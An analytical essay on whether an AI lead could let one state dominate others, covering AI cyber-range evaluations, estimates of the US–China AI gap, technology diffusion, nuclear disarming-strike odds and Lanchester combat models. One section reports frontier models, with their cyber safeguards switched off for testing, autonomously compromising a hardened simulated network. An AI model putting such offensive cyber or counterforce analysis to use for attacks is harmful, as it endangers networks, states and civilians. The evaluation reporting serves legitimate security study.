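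Unlike the other routes, this one would not require the leader to attack anyone, because it could become dominant through economic growth alone. Forethought deliberately leaves aside whether other states would use force to stop the leader. They would have plenty of time to consider doing so, and factories are easier to see than software. The leader would also have to convert some of its civilian production to military use before it could impose its will by force.

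### AI that breaks into computers

An AI needs computing time and a way in to attack a network. If the attack succeeds, the AI's owner can read secrets, steal designs or shut systems down. AI has advanced fastest on this route because an attack requires no factory and a state can run as many copies of the AI as its computers can support.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

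AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
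|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. A human team could attack only a few similar networks at a time, while at $168 each, attacks on ten thousand would cost about $1.7 million in model usage, less than a modern tank.

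AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. This limits what the results show about ordinary customers, but a government with its own copy of a model would presumably switch the safeguards off too. Two other limitations are more important. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the network had no active defenders, whereas an alert security team might notice an intruder during a fifteen-hour attack.

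Real systems are also harder than this range. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models had to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any rated Elite. Military networks probably include some targets at both levels of difficulty.

Even a successful cyberattack may not give a lasting advantage. The victim can disconnect machines, restore them from backups and repair the flaw, which the attacker usually reveals by using it. The attacker also can't be sure what will happen when it shuts down a system it has never been able to rehearse on. A cyberattack is most useful in war if other forces are ready to exploit the confusion while it lasts. It is harder to say whether one could disable a nuclear arsenal, since a few surviving weapons might be enough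 for retaliation.

Defenders gain from the same models, and they can search their own code before anyone attacks it. A state with the better model could find flaws in its rival's systems that the rival's own model had missed, while fixing the flaws in its own. But a follower can catch up by using cyberattacks to steal the leader's models or the research behind them. Of the three routes, cyberattack is the only one in which the weaker side's success directly shrinks the leader's lead.

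### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of the American AI lead over China differ even in the unit they use. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecast a future lead of up to nine months, based on tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one.

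Other figures make the lead look smaller. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts it at about 3% in October. These percentages can't be converted into months, because the difference between two models' scores shrinks as both approach the top of a test, even if one got there much earlier.

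The best AI models that anyone can download are Chinese, so they offer a rough check on the American lead. In 2025, downloadable models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in AISI's cyber tests, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. AISI warned that this might not hold for more recent jumps in capability. Public comparisons also leave out the stronger models that leading American companies keep for their own use, so the real lead could be larger than these figures.

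The doubling formula for factories can also convert a lead in months into a ratio of capabilities. The table uses METR's doubling time for general tasks and, for cyber tasks, the 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The last two rows show what the same lead would produce in industry.

| What is doubling | Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 9-month lead |
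|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of general tasks | 3.6 months | 1.8 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |
| Length of cyber tasks | 4.7 months | 1.6 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Output of a fully automated economy | 1 year | 1.2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Robot production today | 3 years | 1.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

If the best American model can do 27-hour tasks, a nine-month lead means that the best Chinese model can do tasks of just under five hours. This is a big difference, but it does not measure relative military strength. A state with sixteen times as many factories can make sixteen times as many drones, but a model that can do tasks 5.7 times as long does not do 5.7 times as much work, because output also depends on how many copies its owner can run. The side with the weaker model can also often get the same result by having people divide a long task into shorter ones.

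The ratio sometimes understates the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, and its successor always did. But the same lead may make no difference on a task that both models can do. The military value of a nine-month lead depends on which tasks only the newer model can do, and on whether any of them matter to the fighting.

The time horizons themselves may be misleading. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The ratios in the table depend only on the doubling time, so those errors would not change them.

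Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared projections from METR's data with records of how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's horizon on real work also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If real work is the better guide, the same nine-month lead gives a smaller advantage.

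### Is a lead of months like the Gulf War?

Aschenbrenner argues from the Gulf War of 1991 that a short lead in AI could be decisive. In that war, a US-led coalition lost a few hundred soldiers and destroyed much of Iraq's army, then the fourth-largest in the world, in a ground campaign of 100 hours. He attributes this to a technological lead of perhaps twenty to thirty years in areas such as guided weapons, sensors and stealth. If superintelligence compressed decades of research into a few years, he argues, a lead of one to three years, or perhaps even months, could be just as decisive.

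Gubrud had already rejected the comparison in 1997, when Pentagon planners were drawing similar lessons from the war. Iraq was a generation behind, he wrote, with few resources and no allies. Its defeat gave no clue to what would happen if the same American arsenal met a roughly equal force. He also thought that people who imagine future weapons tend to forget that the enemy will adapt.

Aschenbrenner could reply that AI would leave a near-equal rival as outmatched as Iraq was in the Gulf War, but this would require a very large acceleration. Research would have to run about 33 times as fast as normal for a nine-month lead to equal twenty-five years of ordinary progress. At the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, nine months would produce a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate, and that is progress in AI, which does not have to wait for test flights or shipyards. The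 leader would also have to build the new weapons and train people to use them, which took the Gulf War coalition years, before its rival caught up.

So the comparison fails for the AI of late 2026. It could hold later if the research feedback loop became much stronger, which is why Davidson's question about chips matters so much to this argument.

### Does invention give a country power?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that the country that invents a technology usually gains the most from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power through decades of gradual adoption. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other powers, partly because it had many ordinary engineers who could spread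 machine-based manufacturing from one industry to the next. On this view, the number of people and firms able to use AI well could matter more than who has the best model at a given time.

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a new way of fighting spreads more slowly the more it costs and the more an organization must change to use it. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies did more to rebuild their fleets and tactics around it. An AI system that planned battles much better than any general staff would be of limited use to an army whose officers ignored its plans.

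If a technology is expensive and disruptive to adopt, the leader will take longer to benefit from it, but so will its imitators. A state that adapted early could therefore keep its advantage for longer than the gap between its AI models and its rivals' would suggest.

Imitation is the part of the objection that worries Forethought most. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make. Forethought notes that OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model trained to reason at length, made it much easier for others to build similar models, even though it gave little more than a chart of the results. Anyone who can buy access to a model can train another on its answers. Rivals can also take apart any chip or robot they obtain, and use spies and hackers to steal what they can't learn in these ways.

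Commercial incentives would spread the technology further. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by selling AI services abroad. In Forethought's example, workers in a German factory build advanced robots with instructions from an American AI. The robots, and much of the knowledge of how to make them, would then be in Germany. Forethought concludes that to outgrow the rest of the world, one country would probably need a large, coordinated effort to stop this spread, against the interests of its own companies.

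The main reply is that AI could remove many of these obstacles as it replaces human labour. If AI did the research, fewer people would know the secrets. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the web forum LessWrong argues that nobody can place a human spy in a company staffed by AI. The leader's AI could also defend its networks against theft and speed up adoption by training workers, rewriting old software and planning supplies. Ding's historical cases all involved people learning new skills at human speed, so they may be a weaker guide to a technology that can supply the skills itself.

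This reply is strongest for work done on a computer. AI has already sped up software development so much that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code, as Binder notes. It has also sped up parts of AI research and the search for ways to break into computer networks. These gains bear directly on cyberwar.

The evidence for the physical steps is much weaker. Robot production still takes about three years to double, and the tenfold gain from AI-directed labour remains a forecast. Faster design work does not by itself shorten the time needed to build a factory, test-fire a missile enough times to trust it or ship ammunition across an ocean. No one has yet shown that AI can protect secrets better than the companies that build it, and Chinese developers remain within months of the American ones.

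The two halves of the reply are also hard to combine. The leader would have to restrict access to its AI to keep rivals from copying it. But to turn AI into factories and weapons quickly, the leader would have to use it in thousands of firms, bases and supply depots, and the AI could leak from any of them.

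## Could a technological leader disarm a rival that has nuclear weapons?

A state could have far more factories and far better AI than a nuclear-armed rival and still be unable to coerce it. In a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic output of North Korea, yet they have not made it give up its nuclear weapons. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in their essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI will probably not let one great power dominate another while both can retaliate with nuclear weapons. If AI took that ability away from one of them, the other could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

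In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares a conflict between great powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He argues that nuclear weapons make it more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state whose survival is at stake can outbid a much stronger one.

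The leader can escape this auction only by disarming its rival, and Lalwani describes three ways to do that. It could destroy the rival's weapons before they are launched (what strategists call a splendid first strike), keep the order to fire from getting through, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. A real attack would probably combine all three.

### How close to perfect must the attack be?

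Suppose the rival has 200 mobile launchers, each carrying one missile with one warhead. If the attacker has a probability p of destroying each launcher, and its success against one doesn't depend on its success against another, the chance that none survives is:

P = p^200

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | less than one in a billion |
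| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.995% | 0.01 | 99% |

A 99% success rate against each launcher, which would be excellent in almost any other military operation, gives an attacker only a 13% chance of destroying all 200. On average, two missiles survive to strike back. To be 99% sure of destroying every launcher, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 20,000.

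Missile defence makes disarming a rival easier. If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, a defence that stopped nine out of ten surviving missiles would cut each launcher's chance of landing a warhead from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. That would help the attacker as much as raising the 99% to 99.9%. The rival can respond by building more launchers. Doubling their number squares the attacker's chance of complete success, so a chance of 82% falls to 67%, and a chance of 13% falls to less than 2%.

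These figures assume that the attacker's success against each launcher is independent of its success against the others. In practice, the attacker would probably find most of the launchers by the same method, and a flaw in that method would affect them all. In the extreme case, the method has a 99% chance of working against every launcher and a 1% chance of working against none. The attacker still has a 99% chance of destroying any given launcher, and two still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 13% to 99%. In the remaining 1% of cases, all 200 survive.

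Correlated failure therefore improves the attacker's chance of complete success but makes a failed attack much worse. It also makes the odds harder to estimate, because a state can practise tracking individual launchers in peacetime but can't find out whether its rival is hiding a countermeasure to use when attacked. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a countermeasure that would save half the launchers. Even an attacker that otherwise had a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher would then have only about a 74% chance of destroying them all, and a 10% chance of facing about a hundred missiles.

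Fearon doubts that anyone could estimate such odds reliably. The attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse all of it against the real target. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system listed the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons as certain. To attack on that basis, the president would have to trust the system enough to start a nuclear war.

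Winter-Levy notes, though, that strategists disagree about whether the attack has to be perfect. Most academics think it makes little difference whether an attack destroys 90% of Russia's or China's weapons, because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. US policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. By Delaney's definitions, whether an advantage is decisive therefore depends on how much loss a government would accept as well as on its technology. A government that would accept the loss of two cities could have a decisive advantage long before it had an overwhelming one.

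### What would assemblers change?

Gubrud thought mature assemblers could weaken deterrence if nuclear arsenals stayed small. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he imagined machines digging deep shelters for a country's whole population, and a transport system that could empty its cities in a few hours. Self-replicating factories might build all this in days, so a state could wait for a crisis before starting. The factories could also make small, capable interceptors in almost any number.

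Unlike the other measures, the shelters would reduce the number of people each warhead killed, not the number of warheads that got through. The leader might therefore be willing to attack with a less reliable plan.

Gubrud's third idea was covert sabotage. Devices as small as tiny insects could enter a rival's territory and disable its weapons at a set time. He pointed out that states usually tolerate spying in peacetime, but a state that discovered these devices might see them as its last warning before it lost its weapons. It would then have a strong reason to use those weapons.

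He also gave the counterargument that all this assumes the rival does nothing. A state without assemblers can still make nuclear weapons with existing methods. Gubrud estimated that China or India could build tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade, and that a state with America's resources could build hundreds of thousands. With assemblers, he thought, arsenals could reach the millions. Interceptors that could handle 200 missiles might be of little use against 20,000.

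Radiation might also damage molecular machines more easily than ordinary ones. Gubrud thought engineers could make them more resistant only by accepting much worse performance. A desperate state could build weapons mainly to spread radiation, which might disable the leader's machines and would poison living things.

His counterargument has a problem with timing. If the leader can build shelters and interceptors in days and the rival needs a decade to expand its arsenal, the rival has to build the extra warheads years before the leader starts construction, when nobody knows whether assemblers will work.

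### Can AI find the weapons?

Nobody has assemblers, but missiles, sensors and computers have been improving for decades, and some strategists think this has already weakened deterrence. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known version of this argument in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Press updates the argument in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023).

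Missile silos are easy to find but very hard to destroy. Press calculates that two warheads from an American Minuteman III missile had about a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985. With today's guidance, they have about a 96% chance. Planners once avoided sending more than two warheads at a silo because the first explosions could wreck the ones behind them, but better accuracy has greatly reduced that problem. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, a third would raise the chance from 96% to just over 99%.

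Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller bombs. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows with the cube root of its power, so an attacker that halves its typical miss distance can use a bomb one-eighth as powerful. Press thinks that lower civilian casualties might make leaders less reluctant to attack. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) estimates that a future strike with very small warheads might kill tens of thousands of people, while a Cold War strike would have killed millions.

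Even so, an attacker with a 99.2% chance of destroying each of a hundred silos would have slightly less than an even chance of destroying all of them. The rival might also launch its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrived.

Mobile launchers are easy to destroy but hard to find, and AI could make finding them much easier. The United States probably collects far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. AI could pick out likely launchers in this data and greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search or bomb. Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms control negotiator, has warned that mobile missiles and submarines may become vulnerable in this way, according to the Arms Control Association's review of *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*.

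The countermeasures are often simple and don't require the weaker state to have equally good AI. Lalwani and Winter-Levy suggest covering roads with netting, building decoys, and moving launchers at night or under cloud. Driving faster also helps, because the area in which a launcher could be hiding grows with the square of the distance it has travelled since it was last seen. Doubling its speed therefore quadruples the area.

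The 2026 war between Iran and the United States offers some evidence, though Iran had no nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), both sides used AI, and US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. The war then became a contest in which Iranians tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. One military analysis called it a "90-second war", repeated over several months. AI evidently made each hunt very fast, but the hunting went on for months, while an attacker trying to disarm a rival would have to find everything within minutes or hours.

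### Are submarines still safe?

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean is enormous, radar hardly penetrates seawater, and sound travels through it in complicated ways. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one carrying that many escaped, a missile defence that stopped 90% of its warheads would still let twenty through.

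AI would most plausibly find submarines by combining faint clues from many kinds of sensor, each too noisy to be much use by itself. Pimpale imagines a dense network of satellites detecting submarines, which underwater drones would then follow. Gubrud expected that, once an arms buildup was far enough along, miniature sensors in the sea would make it impossible to hide anything as large as a missile submarine. Defenders could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys, or keep their boats in waters they control. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that they could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

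Both camps cite the same study of the Cold War, by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green. Press says that the United States was at times trailing every Soviet submarine, and that the Soviet Union often did not know how vulnerable its fleet was. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was better at tracking submarines than people commonly think, but says it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. They can both be right, because the Soviet Union also had missiles and bombers on land. But the history does show that one of a state's safest weapons can become vulnerable without the state noticing, which is what worries Press most.

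Edward Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) makes the strongest case that hiding will remain possible. Geist argues that combining the readings from these sensors may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows too quickly for any computer to finish. For example, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match twenty sightings from one sensor with twenty from another, and every extra sensor multiplies the possibilities. Computers often find good answers to such problems without trying every combination, so the difficulty may not protect any one launcher or submarine, but the argument is stronger if an attacker has to find all of them.

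Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Insight Turkey's review of the book describes his "fog-of-war machines", which would use AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception to confuse an enemy. Winter-Levy isn't sure that the problem is computationally impossible, but thinks the burden is still on the attacker. Press replies that even the sceptics accept that the people running nuclear forces will feel less confident their weapons can survive.

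### Can AI stop the order, or the missiles?

A cyberattack on a nuclear command network might delay the order to fire long enough for the attacker to find and destroy the weapons. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to affect command networks, and also the hardest to assess. He said so in March 2026, before AI models broke into the hardest test network described earlier, so the danger now looks greater.

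Nuclear command networks are a very different target. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and states keep some of their equipment disconnected from outside networks. An attacker that tests its software on the real network risks the owner noticing and mistaking the test for the start of a war. As with other cyberattacks, the damage would probably not last, so Fearon thinks the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

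Some states have also arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he or she concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Michael Horowitz, 2026) reports that in most accounts, Perimeter would have given local commanders authority to launch if it detected an attack and the General Staff did not respond.

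Missile defence would have to track hundreds of objects moving at about twenty times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than half an hour. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but a rival can disguise how its decoys behave during tests. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop a North Korean attack but not a Russian one.

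Pimpale thinks AI could change this by making interceptors cheap. A defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses the contest, but would win if each interceptor cost $100,000. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

On Pimpale's own figures, a tenfold reduction would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. Even the tenfold figure looks optimistic. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up about 50% to 70% of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To cut costs tenfold, AI would also have to eliminate most of the cost of production, including parts, materials and manual work. Pimpale expects savings there,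 and larger ones in defence than in commercial spaceflight, but he says his forecast doesn't depend on progress in robotics.

Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean by itself, and a state could also try to smuggle a bomb into its enemy's territory. Fearon thinks these options alone make a complete defence very unlikely.

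### Who would adapt faster?

Nearly every countermeasure takes time, so the result depends on whether the leader can exploit a breakthrough before its rival adapts. Winter-Levy thinks that a very fast advance in AI could create a dangerous period, but that armed forces would still need time to test a plan and learn to carry it out.

The leader's need to build new hardware gives the rival some protection. A country can't secretly launch thousands of satellites or fill the oceans with drones, and the work would take years. An American AI lead of nine months or less is too short for that unless AI also makes factories much faster. But a new AI model could immediately improve a state's analysis of data it already collects, and the rival might see no sign of the improvement.

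The best protection against a hidden breakthrough is to have several kinds of weapon. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of destroying all the silos, and the same chance for the mobile launchers and for the submarines. If it needs a different method for each, its chance of destroying everything is only about 51%. Press adds that hunting down mobile weapons may take long enough to warn the rest of the force.

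On this evidence, a disarming strike on Russia looks very unlikely to succeed in the next few years because its arsenal is large and varied. Smaller arsenals are more vulnerable, especially those that rely on one kind of weapon. AI Frontiers puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the United States.

### Acting before the danger arrives

A government has good reason to act on a forecast that a rival will be able to disarm it, because if it waited for proof, it might be too late to respond. It might never see the breakthrough, and new submarines or missiles take years to build.

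Russia seems to have acted this way over missile defence. Fearon writes that Poseidon appears to be partly a response to American missile defences and to the US withdrawal from the treaty that limited them. Those defences were far from able to stop a full Russian attack. China is a less clear example. For years it kept a vulnerable arsenal and said this was enough, but it is now building a force that could survive an attack. Press links the change to China's growing power and ambitions, so fear of new technology may have played little part.

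Building more weapons is slow and expensive. For a state that already has early-warning sensors, a cheaper response is launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when the sensors report an attack, before any incoming missile has landed. The state's missiles then don't have to survive an attack, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a malfunction.

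New weapons could leave less time for such judgment. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and decide how to respond, and that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could reduce this to less than ten. A government that feared losing its leaders or its communications might also give junior commanders advance permission to launch.

Horowitz expects that states that doubt they could retaliate will take the greatest risks with AI in their own nuclear forces. For example, they might automate early warning to gain a few minutes. Developers would have to train such a system on simulations, because there have been no large nuclear attacks to learn from, and officers might trust its warnings too much. He also sees reasons for restraint, since armed forces want equipment that works and leaders want to keep control over nuclear weapons. In November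 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use them.

Even precautions that seem safer carry risks. Winter-Levy notes that launchers will have more accidents if they drive faster, and that forces are harder to control if they communicate less to avoid interception. Press believes a state can protect itself by combining mobile weapons with well-protected fixed ones, without launch on warning or a huge buildup. But that takes money and years of work, and a frightened government could put its existing missiles on higher alert much sooner.

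## Would peace hold between two states that both had these technologies?

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud expected a standoff between near-equals rather than the triumph of one state, partly because universities and companies in many countries were already working towards molecular machines. No government faced a threat like the one that started the American atomic bomb project, so he expected the technology to arrive with a civilian industry that grew up in several countries at once. If a democracy did get far ahead, he still doubted that it would use its lead to stop others from catching up. He thought its leaders would be reluctant to attack a large country that had not provoked them, even one that had lost its nuclear weapons.

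He also expected equally matched countries to have more to quarrel about. Countries that could make nearly everything from local materials would trade less and lose one reason to stay on good terms. They could also start mining the oceans, Antarctica and space, where ownership is unsettled. Treder agreed about trade and doubted that a nuclear-style balance would keep the peace. Building nuclear weapons takes a large industrial effort that other countries can track, whereas molecular factories could make weapons out of sight, and probably in many more countries.

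But Gubrud's central claim was that the technology itself would give each side reasons to build first and to shoot first, even without a quarrel.

### The rush to build

Suppose one state secretly starts a buildup before the other has begun one. If replicators double every fifteen minutes and the other state takes half an hour to notice, it is already behind by four to one. Gubrud thought even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a successful surprise attack. Each state therefore has a reason to start building at the first sign of trouble, and knows that its rival does too.

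He thought small differences between the two states would make matters worse. A state with slower replicators or less territory might start early and in secret to make up for it. Once the rival found out, it might feel it had to attack before losing its advantage. A superpower with a large, older arsenal might attack when it saw a newcomer growing faster. The race would continue even after material ran out, because each side would keep redesigning its weapons and trying to seize more material from places nobody owned.

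Gubrud doubted that a state would long keep far fewer weapons than it could cheaply make. This is probably the weakest step in his argument because, as he acknowledged, the Cold War superpowers showed that kind of restraint with nuclear weapons. Self-replicating factories would undermine such restraint only if extra weapons were worth much more in a fight than extra warheads were.

### What are extra numbers worth?

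The English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed an answer in articles in 1914, which he turned into a book in 1916. *Tactical Concentration and Surprise-in Theory* (Taylor, 1985) describes his answer as a simple mathematical expression of the principle of concentration.

Suppose two forces, with B and R units, shoot at each other. Each unit in the first force destroys enemy units at a rate b, and each unit in the second at a rate r. Then:

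dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the fight:

bB² − rR² = constant

A force's strength is therefore the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number, which is why people call this the square law. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

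If the units on both sides are equally good, the winner ends the fight with √(B² − R²) units. A force twice as large as its enemy keeps √3/2, or about 87%, of its units. A force four times as large keeps 97%. Half an hour of unnoticed building could thus turn a fight that would destroy both sides into one in which the attacker loses 3% of its force.

If Lanchester's square law holds, the quality of weapons matters less than their number. A side outnumbered two to one needs weapons four times as effective just to fight to a draw. AI that doubled the effectiveness of every drone would make up for a disadvantage of only about 1.4 to 1. A state that had fallen behind in numbers therefore couldn't easily make up the difference with better designs.

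### The advantage of surprise

Gubrud's second danger comes after both sides have built their forces. No border would separate the two forces at sea or in orbit. He imagined oceans full of small armed machines from both sides, each within close range of its enemies.

An attacker could send an encrypted order shortly beforehand and have all its machines strike at the same moment. The victim's machines might have orders to shoot back automatically, but no warning can travel faster than light, so if the attacker used lasers in orbit, a warning could arrive no sooner than the beam. Under water, machines would mostly have to signal by sound, which takes about two-thirds of a second to travel a kilometre. A weapon ten metres from its target and moving at 50 metres a second would reach it in a fifth of a second.

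If the machines are spread evenly through a volume of sea, a thousand times as many will be ten times closer together, and a strike will take a tenth of the time. Two states would therefore become more dangerous to each other as they built more machines, even if they matched each other's buildup.

The square law shows how much a surprise attack could help. If two forces are equal and a first strike destroys 30% of the enemy, the attacker finishes the battle with √(1 − 0.49), or about 71%, of its force. The last column of the table gives the corresponding result under Lanchester's linear law, which applies when units fight one against one, as with swords, or fire blindly into an area. Under the linear law, doubling a force only doubles its strength.

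| Share of an equal enemy force destroyed by the first strike | Attacker's survivors, square law | Attacker's survivors, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 10% |
| 30% | 71% | 30% |
| 50% | 87% | 50% |
| 75% | 97% | 75% |

Destroying half the enemy force by surprise is worth as much as being one replicator generation ahead.

Gubrud thought land borders would be somewhat safer. Missiles near a border could do enormous damage in the first minutes of a war, but the time they needed to do it would not keep falling towards zero as the buildup continued.

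His argument about mingled forces has a gap, because a machine that can detect an incoming weapon doesn't need a warning from elsewhere to shoot back. If the weapon takes a fifth of a second to arrive and the target can react in a hundredth, both machines may be destroyed, and the attacker gains little. Surprise helps the attacker most with beams, or with devices that have already attached themselves to their targets. But machines meant to deter an attack by shooting back this quickly would have to fire without human approval, and a single malfunction might start a war.

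### Does the square law describe real battles?

The law assumes that every unit can find and reach every enemy unit, and that it moves on to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last one. It also assumes that units stay equally effective throughout, nobody retreats and no reinforcements arrive.

Early evidence for Lanchester's law was encouraging, but later tests went badly. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, added a term for American reinforcements and found that the equations described the battle for Iwo Jima. Johnson (1990), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, reviewed tests of the law against historical data and concluded that it had failed most of them. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither the square law nor the linear law fitted that campaign. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the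 Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used daily records of both battles and found that the basic laws all fitted about equally poorly.

The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests in a row that failed to establish the square law. This is less evidence than it seems, because the nine include the work by Lucas and Turkes, and all used data that the institute had developed.

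Kursk and the Ardennes were also sprawling battles in which most units could not see each other. Identical machines at close range would come nearer to Lanchester's assumptions. Aircraft should too, but Horwood, MacKay and Price found that air combat does not follow the square law. In their data from several air campaigns, it mattered a good deal which side was attacking.

The law therefore helps explain how Gubrud's argument works, but it isn't useful for predicting a war. If the forces are equal, the side that strikes first wins under either law. Under the linear law, though, an attacker whose first strike destroys 30% of the enemy still loses 70% of its own force by the end, so striking first is much less tempting.

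### What if defence is cheaper than attack?

Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Strategists call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence–defence balance. If enormous arsenals made defence easier, the rush to build them might end in a fairly safe stalemate.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study how the balance changes when both sides invest more. In their model of an invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly along the border. The attacker concentrates its troops at a few places, but only a limited number can usefully fight at each. The table shows an example with ten places, room for 1,000 soldiers from each side at each place, and an attacker that needs to outnumber the defenders two to one to break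 through.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each place | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | none |

When both sides add troops, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit more weak points. Eventually the defender has enough troops to cover all of them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each find some at random. If each finds five, the attacker has on average 2.5 flaws that the defender missed. If each finds eight, the average falls to 1.6, and if both find all ten, it falls to zero. Better AI tools on both sides could therefore make cyberattacks easier for a while and then harder.

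Missile defence doesn't seem to work this way. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping one missile and 100 interceptors face 100 missiles, about ten missiles get through. With 10,000 of each, about 1,000 get through, so the target is no harder to destroy. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, but far from certain, that drone swarms will eventually favour the defender, since drones can hover around a target, coordinate their movements and fight several attackers in turn.

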